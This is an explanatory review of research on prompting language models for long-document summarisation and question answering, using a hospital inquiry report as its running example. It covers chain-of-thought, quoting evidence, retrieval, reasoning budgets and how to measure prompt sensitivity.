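Self-correction and iterative refinement are both based on the idea that a model may find faults in a finished draft that it could not avoid while writing. Liu and colleagues tested a version that used a second call to have the model check the draft for factual errors, missing claims and statements the source does not support. The model then revised the draft once.

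In Yuan and Zhang's version of iterative refinement, one model call scores the draft from 1 to 5 and suggests what to add, remove, rephrase or shorten. Another call applies the suggestions, with instructions to ignore any that would introduce unsupported content. The cycle repeats until the draft scores 5 and needs no changes, or until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

In the earlier hospital example, suppose the draft says that the managers told the regulator only in November, "after the shortage had killed two patients". A model revising the draft against the inquiry report could add that the inquiry did not establish the cause of the deaths. It could also delete the phrase, which would make the summary faithful but leave out the deaths.

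Liu and colleagues suspect that revision tends to remove content the model is uncertain about, sometimes at the expense of coverage. This could explain why self-correction had the best result for faithfulness, with a human win rate of 0.64. It fits less well with the result for informativeness, which also rose slightly, from 0.69 with the detailed prompt alone to 0.71 with self-correction. It doesn't fit the result for conciseness either, since deleting content should make a summary shorter, yet self-correction scored lower than any other condition.

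The differences between self-correction and chain-of-thought are too small to say which is better, but the two methods require different amounts of input. Chain-of-thought processes the inquiry report once, using 60,000 input tokens, while self-correction processes it twice, using 120,000. A single round of iterative refinement uses 180,000 because it requires a draft, an evaluation and a revision.

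Another approach is to write several drafts and merge them. *Multi2* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on groups of related documents with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using a differently worded prompt for each draft. To measure coverage, GPT-4o broke a human reference summary into separate facts and checked how many appeared in the new summary. The table gives the results on groups of news articles, where GPT-4o mini did the merging.

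| Method | Share of reference facts covered |
|---|---|
| Single draft | 47.1% |
| Best of six drafts, chosen by a model | 48.3% |
| Six drafts merged, without the source | 51.7% |
| Six drafts merged, with the source | 54.6% |

Choosing the best draft hardly helped, because it leaves out findings that appear only in the other drafts, whereas merging can combine findings from several drafts. Likewise, human raters scored Yuan and Zhang's best-of-three strategy no higher for completeness than the plain prompt.

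However, Cao and colleagues' measure counts the facts a summary includes and does not penalise extra length, so a merged summary could do better just by being longer. They did not collect human ratings or measure faithfulness separately. For the inquiry report, producing six drafts and merging them with access to the source would mean reading 420,000 tokens. The official would then still have to fit the combined findings into the same 300 words, which was the original difficulty.

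### More reasoning inside the model

With a reasoning model, the official can also get more intermediate work by raising the reasoning budget, without changing the prompt. Yuan and Zhang tested this on GPT-5 with the plain prompt, using how-to articles, scientific papers and scientific tables. They raised the budget from "minimal", the lowest setting, to "high". AlignScore fell as the budget rose, SummaC fell less, and ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same.

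They call this "over-thinking" and suggest that a model which reasons for longer may fill gaps that the source leaves open. The inquiry report has such a gap. Night shifts were short of nurses and two patients died on night shifts, so a model that keeps looking for connections might conclude that the shortage caused the deaths. But the clearest sign of decline comes from AlignScore, whose results on scientific papers were so erratic that the decline may be smaller than it appears, or may not be real.

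Yuan and Zhang repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the results for scientific papers, with all scores out of 100.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.84 | 48.31 | 87.79 |
| 256 | 22.78 | 47.56 | 97.61 |
| 1,024 | 19.54 | 53.17 | 74.72 |

The summaries produced with the largest budget had the best SummaC score but the worst AlignScore, so these results don't show whether they became more or less faithful. On news articles, both scores were highest at 256 tokens. ROUGE fell on the scientific papers at 1,024 tokens, but a change in length could have caused the drop. Even the largest budget is small for a reasoning model, so the test provides little evidence about much longer reasoning.

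Other studies compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, which changes more than the amount of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired three reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Their longest inputs were meeting transcripts, averaging about 6,000 tokens for product meetings and over 13,000 for academic and committee meetings. The models received no worked examples for this task. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for summaries of committee meetings that answered a specific query.

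| Reasoning model | Score | Model without built-in reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 27.89 | GPT-4o | 29.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.16 | DeepSeek-V3 | 27.12 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.29 | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.03 |

The reasoning model scored lower in every pair, as it did for the academic and product meetings. (The rows that should combine all three types of meeting only repeat the committee scores.) Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be wordy and to make more factual errors in summaries. ROUGE can support only a weaker claim, because the references for committee meetings averaged about 80 tokens and a wordy summary would score badly against them even if it were entirely correct.

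GPT-5's long summaries also scored poorly on ROUGE in Yuan and Zhang's study, although human raters considered them the most complete and faithful. Jin and colleagues tested models older than GPT-5.

More recent work on unsupported claims mostly involves other tasks. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests what models write about things that do not exist. Reasoning models made things up more often than other models, but a larger reasoning budget did not increase the rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made things up less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. This suggests that the difference comes from something other than the amount of reasoning, perhaps from how developers train these models. But *PhantomBench* tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, whereas the official's model is given the facts.

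*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) is closer to the official's situation because it tested small reasoning models on questions about a text they had been given. Claims that the text did not support appeared more often in the models' reasoning than in their answers. Sometimes the answer was right even though the reasoning behind it was not faithful to the text.

An unsupported step does no harm to a one-word answer that turns out to be correct, but it could damage a summary. If a model wrongly writes in its notes that the shortage killed two patients, that sentence is in the context window when it starts the summary, and is shorter and easier to use than the passage it misstates. Liu and colleagues' instruction to find evidence for each claim before writing gives the model a chance to catch the mistake, whereas "Think step by step" includes no such check.

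Better detection of unsupported claims would help settle how reasoning affects faithfulness. The company Vectara has ranked models by their rate of unsupported claims since 2023, originally using a specialised detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the limits of current detectors and introduces an LLM judge that receives human-labelled examples of unsupported claims. A ranking of different models still can't isolate the effect of reasoning. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the same model on the same documents at several reasoning budgets and check the claims in each summary with a measure that agrees with human readers.

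## Prompts for finding and using evidence in long documents

To answer a question about the inquiry report, a model has to find the relevant passages and then reason correctly about them, and it can fail at either step. Asked how long the managers had the written warning before they told the regulator, a model might miss the sentence about November, or it might find both dates but reason badly and answer "nine months". An instruction to search every chapter might prevent the first error, but it would not improve the subtraction.

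### How much each difficulty costs

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested finding evidence and using it separately, with 1,452 questions about real PDFs, such as financial reports and manuals. In one condition, models saw only the pages that human annotators had marked as containing the evidence, and in another they worked through the whole PDF. The table gives the accuracy of four of the nine models, with half credit for partly correct answers.

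| Model | Question only | Relevant pages | Whole PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 79.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.4 points lower when it had to find the right pages than when it was given them, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 2.6 points lower. Even with the right pages, the best model lost nearly a fifth of the marks, so for the newest models, using the evidence is now a bigger problem on this benchmark than finding it.

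The small gaps probably understate how much having to search lowers accuracy. A third of the benchmark's questions are about single-page charts, where the model sees the same page in both conditions. The researchers also split PDFs of more than eight pages into batches and merged the findings, so the test doesn't measure how well a model reads 100 pages at once. Adding typed copies of the tables raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points, so many of the remaining errors came from misreading tables. Most of the inquiry report is plain text, but a model could misread its appendix of night-shift figures in the same way.

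Searching is harder when the question and the evidence share no words. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes such overlap. The question is which character cannot eat Brandade, and the evidence is a sentence saying that Stuart has been vegan for years. The model has to know that Brandade contains fish to connect them. Likewise, the consultant's January email might never use the word "warning".

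Small models still do badly on this kind of search. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering test, it fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

Long input can also harm a model's reasoning after it has found the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler text between the information and the question in short problems. They separately tested whether the model could recite the problem word for word. When filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

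Even blank space affected answers. In one problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that x3 could not be worked out because x2 was unknown.

Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on grade-school maths, from 87.8%, and by 1.0 point on exam questions. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on the maths rose by 6.2 points. Du and colleagues ran the recitation test only on two small models, partly because the larger ones sometimes refused to recite. The evidence that reasoning fails despite perfect recall therefore comes from models much weaker than those the official would use.

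### Where the evidence is

The position of a passage can affect how well a model uses it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 summarise groups of documents, or scientific papers divided into sections. A checking model called MiniCheck then compared each summary sentence with every document and kept the highest score. On most datasets, sentences about the first and last documents were better supported than sentences about those in the middle.

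In another test, Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end. The table gives the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries.

| Dataset | Average input (words) | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related-work abstracts | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Medical papers | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
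| News articles | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position for the abstracts and the news, but slightly better than the other positions for both kinds of paper. On the longest inputs, GPT-4o did far better when the important documents came last. Wan and colleagues suggest that models shift their attention towards the end once the input passes a certain length. At 35,000 words, the inquiry report is longer than the scientific papers but shorter than the sets of 100 documents. The gap between those lengths is large, so these results don't predict which chapters a model would handle worst.

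MiniCheck is also a weak judge of long summaries. When Wan and colleagues compared it with human labels, its balanced accuracy was 63.3%, while guessing would give 50%. Differences of one or two points in the table probably mean little, but the gap between 62.7 and 84.6 is harder to attribute to MiniCheck's errors.

The simplest remedy tested was to end the prompt with a sentence such as "Focus on the top documents". Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or the end generally improved faithfulness to the documents there. Telling it to focus on the middle was less reliable. This improved faithfulness to the middle documents on two datasets, but on the medical papers, the prompt to focus on the top documents improved it most.

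A focus instruction also requires the official to know which part needs attention. "Take particular care with chapters 8 to 12" gives the model useful information if those chapters contain the inquiry's account of the managers' decisions, but an official who hasn't read the report wouldn't know to write it.

The position of the question matters too. In *Ref-Long* (2025), a benchmark on identifying which documents contain given information, Llama-3.1-8B did better with the question after the documents, while Llama-3.1-70B did better with it before them. The official could try both positions on a few questions with known answers. Anyone comparing two prompt strategies should keep the question in the same place, since moving it may cause any difference in the results.

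### Quoting the evidence before answering

With quote-first prompting, a form of chain-of-thought, the model copies out the evidence and then answers. The official might write:

> Quote every passage that bears on when the managers received a written warning and when they told the regulator. Give the chapter for each. Then work out how long they waited.

The model might proceed like this:

1. It copies the sentence saying that a ward sister wrote to the managers in March 2019.
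2. It copies the sentence saying that they told the regulator in November.
3. It subtracts March from November and answers "eight months".

By the third step, both dates are within a few dozen tokens of the answer, instead of somewhere in the preceding 60,000. The quotations also let the official check the answer without searching the report.

The word "every" matters in this prompt because a model that stops after one passage about a warning may miss the January email in chapter 7 and the finding in chapter 11 that the manager never opened it. Its answer would still be right, but the official wouldn't learn that the managers could have known two months earlier.

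Quoting leaves the whole report in the context window. Du and colleagues removed it by having the model recite the relevant information, then starting a new prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems with essays as filler.

| Filler tokens | Direct answer | Recite, then answer in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
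| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting produced a 31-point gain in the last row, but it also helped by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a shorter input, perhaps from restating the problem.

GPT-4o gained much less on two sets of questions about collections of documents. With 64,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.4% on one set and from 67.0% to 70.6% on the other. Du and colleagues did not report results for the small models on these questions, because those models failed to find the evidence and so did worse with the method than when they answered directly. When the second prompt contains only quotations, the model can't use a passage it failed to quote.

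Banerjee and colleagues tested a lighter version in which the model gives the line numbers of its evidence without copying the text. They used questions that require facts from two to four news articles, and mixed those articles with 20 others. The input averaged about 58,000 tokens, almost the same length as the inquiry report. The two prompts differed by one sentence, so this comparison isolates the effect of that sentence better than most comparisons do.

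| Model | Correct, answer only | Correct, with line numbers | Correct and cited every required line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 78% | 28% |

There were only 50 questions, so each counts for two points. GPT-5's gain of two questions and Gemini's loss of one could each be due to chance. Sonnet's gain of seven questions is more promising. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so it may pick out the relevant lines without being told to.

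Banerjee and colleagues describe citing as a scaffold for reasoning. The last column complicates this explanation, because Sonnet improved most but rarely cited all the evidence. Perhaps looking for some of the right lines is enough to help, or the request for evidence makes the model more careful.

On the NoLiMa test, asking for line numbers raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points with inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. The inquiry report is shorter, at about 210,000 characters. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did not benefit. The NoLiMa comparison isolates the effect of citing less well, because the citing prompt also told the models to use only the supplied text and to respond "NA" if it did not contain the answer. On an easier test with planted facts, where the models were already nearly perfect, citing made no measurable difference.

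A model asked to cite evidence may still not follow that evidence. Banerjee and colleagues planted sentences that contradict common knowledge, such as one saying that falafel contains minced lamb, and asked questions that depended on them. Even with the citing prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on these questions was 8%, down from 28% when the planted sentences were true. The stronger GLM-5.2 fell only from 79% to 72%. An inquiry report may also contradict what a model learned in training, for example if early newspaper stories blamed the wrong person.

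Quotations can be wrong. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), which describes a system for extracting facts about healthcare software, found that the model sometimes spliced separate pieces of text into one quotation. It did this in 6% of quotations when it reported one relationship per call, and in 15% when it reported four to seven. The official might therefore get cleaner quotations by asking one question at a time. An ordinary program can catch splices by searching the report for each quotation, which is cheaper and more dependable than asking a model whether the quotation is real.

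A genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer. The same system used a second model to check the extracted relationships. This second model accepted 162 of 176 true relationships without the quotation but only 141 with it, which suggests that a poorly chosen quotation can lead the checker to reject a true relationship.

More specific instructions can help models check evidence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that point to the wrong page. The revised prompt told the model to check that the quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the claim rather than just covering the same topic. Recall rose by 9.7 to 27.8 points on one set of difficult cases and by 6.5 to 35.5 points on another, depending on the model. The prompt also included an example of a related but wrong page, so the instructions may not account for all of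 the improvement.

### Chain-of-thought on long-document questions

A general request for reasoning has a smaller but fairly consistent record. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested every model with and without chain-of-thought on 503 multiple-choice questions about material ranging from 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, legal documents and computer code.

The ten open-weight models gained 3.4 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 7.0. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 50.1% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41.0% to 46.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which already reasoned before answering, fell from 57.7% to 56.2%. This drop of seven or eight questions is weak evidence that the extra instruction harmed o1-preview's performance, but there is no sign that it helped.

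The published scores do not show that chain-of-thought is especially useful for long documents, since the gain did not grow with length. Averaged over the ten open-weight models, the gain was 3.7 points for material under 32,000 words, 3.3 for 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 3.3 for anything longer. However, the longest group is a poor test of reading whole books, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that exceeded the model's context window.

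Some of the gain may also come from answer format. One version of Mistral Large rose from 19.5% to 31.2% on the middle group. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of its direct responses may not have contained a valid choice.

Bai and colleagues told question writers to avoid questions that required counting large numbers. Chain-of-thought has a clearer advantage on questions like these, such as the official's total of night shifts, so the benchmark may underestimate its value for them. The question writers also had to avoid simple look-up questions, so the results are a poor guide to prompts for finding a single date.

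Chain-of-thought raised scores on NoLiMa, but scores still fell as the text got longer, particularly beyond 16,000 tokens. Writing out steps can help a model connect "vegan" with "Brandade" once it has found Stuart's sentence, but it is less clear how the steps would help it find that sentence.

### Answering from a summary written for the question

A model can restate the relevant evidence in a short summary instead of quoting passages. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, tested this before training models to do it. They gave Qwen3.5-Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 questions about documents that averaged 15,190 tokens. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a summary from the document without seeing the correct answer. In other conditions, Qwen wrote its own summary in a separate call.

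| What the answering model received | Summary length (tokens) | Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | None | 72.6% | 89.0% |
| Claude's summary | 460 | 93.0% | 97.4% |
| Document and Claude's summary | 460 | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Document and Qwen's short summary | 140 | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Document and Qwen's medium summary | 600 | 77.8% | Not tested |
| Document and Qwen's long summary | 1,040 | 85.9% | Not tested |

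The rise from 72.6% to 93.0% cannot be attributed to short inputs alone, because Claude had already done much of the question-answering. It wrote its summary for the specific question and could state the answer there. If the official asked how long the managers waited and the summary contained the sentence "They waited eight months," Qwen would only need to repeat it.

Qwen's own summaries are better evidence about a prompt strategy. The longest raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while the shortest lowered it by 3.3. A short summary may omit information needed for the answer, and an incorrect one may distract the model from the document. The longer summaries also gave Qwen more computation, so a fair control would let it reason about the document in any form for another thousand tokens.

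The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 questions, only 23 of which were in the longest of three length groups. The published averages weight each group equally, so those 23 questions account for a third of every average. If each question is weighted equally instead, Qwen's long summary raises its accuracy from 75% to 87%, still a substantial gain.

Opus did slightly worse with the document and the summary together than with the summary alone, whereas Qwen did better with the two together. Keeping the report in the prompt is probably safer for the official, because the model can then find an important qualification that the summary omits.

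A summary can also introduce an error. In one example from Xia and colleagues, a model trained to use their method found a relevant passage about Han Kang's novel *The Vegetarian*. It then wrote that the judges of the International Booker Prize had called the book unsettling, subtle and beautiful. That was not in the passage, but the claim went into the summary and led to the wrong answer. The untrained version of the model answered correctly.

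### Splitting the document and merging the results

A user can also shorten each input by splitting the document. For a summary, the usual method is to summarise each part and then merge the partial summaries, either all at once or in pairs. A document with twenty chapters takes 20 calls to summarise the chapters, and merging in pairs takes 19 more calls over five rounds. In incremental updating, the model instead revises one running summary as it receives each new chapter.

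A finding can be lost at any stage of summarizing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of being kept at each stage. After a chapter summary and one merge, the chance that it is in the final summary is 0.9² = 81%. With five rounds of merging instead of one, the chance falls to 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. Important findings should be kept more often than this, but a model that has seen only one chapter may not recognize that a qualification such as "the manager never opened the email" is important.

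Wan and colleagues tested these methods with GPT-4o on inputs short enough to fit in one prompt. Merging and incremental updating both produced less faithful summaries than the plain prompt on every dataset they tried. With incremental updating, the final summary tended to stay close to either the first document or the last. The scores may somewhat understate how faithful the merged summaries were, because MiniCheck, like SummaC, can give a low score to an accurate sentence that combines evidence from two places. Wan and colleagues also did not tune their prompts carefully. Still, their results do not support splitting a document that fits in the context window.

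The usual way to answer questions about a long document is retrieval-augmented generation. A program divides the document into chunks, compares each with the question and gives the model only the closest matches. This works well for a fact in a single passage but less well when the answer needs several passages, because some of them may not resemble the question.

Banerjee and colleagues measured this on 2,255 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. The ten best-matching chunks included at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but all the required facts for only 19%. If the official asked when managers first received a warning, the program might find the ward sister's letter and miss chapter 11, which mentions an unopened email but no warning.

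Chunks also lose the context around them. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues combined eleven research papers and asked questions that identified one of them by an author's surname or a few words of its title. On the 38 answerable questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 when given all the papers and 0.47 when given three retrieved paragraphs. When the program added the title, abstract and section structure to those paragraphs, the score rose to 0.57. A chunk of the inquiry report that says "he wrote again the following Tuesday" would also need its chapter title, and probably the page before it.

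Retrieval seems to be losing its advantage over whole documents as models improve. In 2024, Bai and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with the full 128,000-token window. In VELD-QA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.4% with three retrieved pages and 56.0% with the whole PDF, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9% with three pages and 79.1% with the whole PDF. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) also found that whole documents worked better, with 75.9% of 162 answers correct, compared with 67.3% for retrieval by meaning.

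Splitting is still necessary when the text exceeds the context window. An archive of fifty inquiry reports would be about 3 million tokens, three times what current flagship models accept. Retrieval might also be worthwhile for asking thousands of questions about one report, because it costs less.

### From a prompt strategy to a different system

Asking the model to quote the evidence and then answer changes only the prompt. Du and colleagues' method needs a second call, and its answer depends on what the program passes to that call. Retrieval adds a separate model to compare texts, a chunk size and a number of chunks, any of which can change the result. If a retrieval system with a long prompt gives better answers than a plain prompt with the whole report, the official can't tell whether the prompt's wording made any difference.

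Other methods alter the answering model itself. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* changes how a model handles token positions, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. In the same comparison, a tool that compresses the prompt lowered accuracy to 13.2%, so shortening the input does not help if it removes the evidence.

The main results in Xia and colleagues also come from trained models rather than from a prompt. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 on seven long-document benchmarks, against 22.4 for the larger Qwen3.8-27B, when each could write at most 4,000 tokens. That limit cut off many of Qwen's responses. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Qwen scored 43.7 and the trained model 33.6.

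## Prompt sensitivity: definition and size

Most of the experiments described so far tested one wording of each prompt strategy, so their results may partly reflect the researchers' choice of words. To judge such results, it helps to know how much scores change when only the wording changes.

### What counts as the same request

Prompt sensitivity is how much measured performance varies across wordings that ask for the same thing, when the model M, the documents D, the settings S and the strategy stay fixed. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of sensitivity, calls these wordings "intent-preserving". Each wording *w* has an average quality Q(*w*, M, D, S), and prompt sensitivity is the spread of these averages. The result depends on the choice of wordings as well as on the model.

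Prompt sensitivity is different from the effect of a strategy, which is the difference between the strategies' average scores across wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four wordings of the plain prompt produce summaries with 9, 11, 8 and 10 of the inquiry's main findings, and four wordings of chain-of-thought produce summaries with 10, 12, 9 and 11. The averages are 9.5 and 10.5, so chain-of-thought adds one finding on average. But the scores within each strategy differ by up to three findings. An experimenter who compared only the second plain wording with the third chain-of-thought wording would conclude that chain-of-thought loses two findings.

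Scores also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small models each summarise a news article 100 times with the same prompt and default settings. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, BERTScores had a standard deviation of only 0.017, but AlignScores, which measure faithfulness, covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. The published statistics imply that two of its summaries differed in AlignScore by about 0.33 on average. AlignScore gave erratic results in other experiments too, so the summaries may have been more alike than this suggests. Still, anyone who ran two wordings once each on this article could easily mistake random variation for prompt sensitivity.

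Rewording a prompt can also change what the official is asking for. "Which managers knew about the warning?" excludes the ward sister who wrote it, while "Who knew about the warning?" includes her. Different answers to these two questions are consistent with the model following both prompts correctly.

"Be concise" is a borderline case. If the prompt already sets a limit of 300 words, a careful civil servant would write much the same summary with or without it. If the prompt has no limit, it changes the request to one for a shorter summary, so a drop in coverage would be reasonable. "Summarise the report" and "Summarise the report's findings" are also close in meaning, but the second could justify leaving out the recommendations. "Think step by step" leaves the desired result unchanged but switches to another strategy, so its effect isn't prompt sensitivity either.

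Researchers can check whether wordings are equivalent before testing them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword 285 prompts while keeping every number, condition and option. Two judges then checked the meaning and the constraints, among other things, and the researchers dropped any prompt that either judge rejected, which left 262.

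### Range, standard deviation and ranking

The table shows invented results for three models and four wordings of a plain prompt. Each score is the percentage of an inquiry's main findings that the summaries include.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 1.4 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 66 | 46 | 58 | 24 | 10.2 |
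| C | 52 | 54 | 50 | 56 | 53 | 6 | 2.2 |

The range, sometimes called the performance spread, is the best score minus the worst. It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two wordings and can grow but not shrink as researchers test more. A range over 100 wordings is therefore not comparable with a range over ten.

The standard deviation uses every score. Model B's scores are 12, 8, 8 and 12 points from its average of 58, so its standard deviation is:

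√((12² + 8² + 8² + 12²) / 4) = √104 ≈ 10.2

Another kind of measure looks at whether the wording changes the order of the models. With wording 1, the order is B, A, C, and with wording 2 it is A, C, B. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. Model A moves by one place, B by two and C by one, so the squared differences add up to 6:

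ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 / (3 × 8) = −0.5

The six pairs of wordings have correlations of 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which average 0. Anyone who ranked these models with one wording would learn little about their ranking with another.

Scores can shift a lot without any change in ranking, for example if a new wording lowers every model's score by 20 points. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' ideas are, therefore reports both rank correlations and differences in scores. The models had to describe a creature from another planet, and the researchers reworded this request five times. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the six wordings. Each new wording had only ten responses per model, so some of this variation is probably random. Some of the wordings also replaced "creature" with "organism", which might suggest a plant or a microbe.

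### The early evidence

The best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after labels like "Passage" and "Answer". It tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points.

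Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, the other model won by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 short tasks with reworded instructions, averaging more than 175 wordings per task for most of them. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Falcon-7B succeeded 81% of the time when the prompt said the word should "not contain" the letter, but 19% when it said "not have". The scores fit a test of 26 items, presumably one for each letter, so the drop would be from 21 successes to five. That is too large to dismiss as noise, but the researchers picked this extreme example from thousands of comparisons.

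Prompt sensitivity does not necessarily fall as models get larger. According to a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's best and worst prompts scored 45 points apart.

Testing hundreds of wordings is expensive. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 wordings would require 1.4 million answers from each model. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how to estimate the results from a small sample. The simplest version of their method gives each wording *i* a strength θ and each question *j* a difficulty β:

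probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The method estimates these numbers from the available answers and uses them to predict the remaining answers. If a wording did well on the questions tried so far, the method predicts that it will do well on others of similar difficulty. A version that also used information about each wording's text could estimate the distribution of scores across all 100 wordings from as many answers as it takes to test two.

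Polo and colleagues also ran the full test on 15 open-weight models. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst wordings were typically about 10 points apart. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every wording. Wordings that helped in one subject often didn't help in the next, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out. The official has one report and a handful of questions, so gains and losses have much less chance to cancel out.

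### How much comes from rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In many multiple-choice tests, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having the model write a full answer. One of the paper's prompts asks for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction would start with "I", so the probability it gives to the letter "B" as its first token is weak evidence of which option it would choose.

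They tested seven models with twelve wordings on six benchmarks. An LLM judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy was 28 points with the probability method and 0.5 with the judge. Rankings became more stable too:

| Benchmark | Models | Average rank correlation, rigid scoring | Average rank correlation, LLM judge |
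|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result supports Hua and colleagues' argument, because that benchmark's scoring program recognises equivalent forms of the same answer and gave stable rankings without a judge. They also tested Llama 2, and using the judge reduced the standard deviation of its scores from 14 points to 2. Older models were therefore less sensitive than they had seemed. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related problem with probability scoring, where adding paraphrases of only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points. The apparent fault in how Vats and colleagues' program read answers may be another case of rigid scoring.

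But some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge's rankings of the four models had a correlation of only 0.50. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered with all twelve wordings. The share of questions that were always right or always wrong ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Over all six benchmarks it was 73%. The other quarter or so were answered correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others. Even if average accuracy is stable, the official who needs to know when the managers received the warning could therefore get a wrong answer because of the wording.

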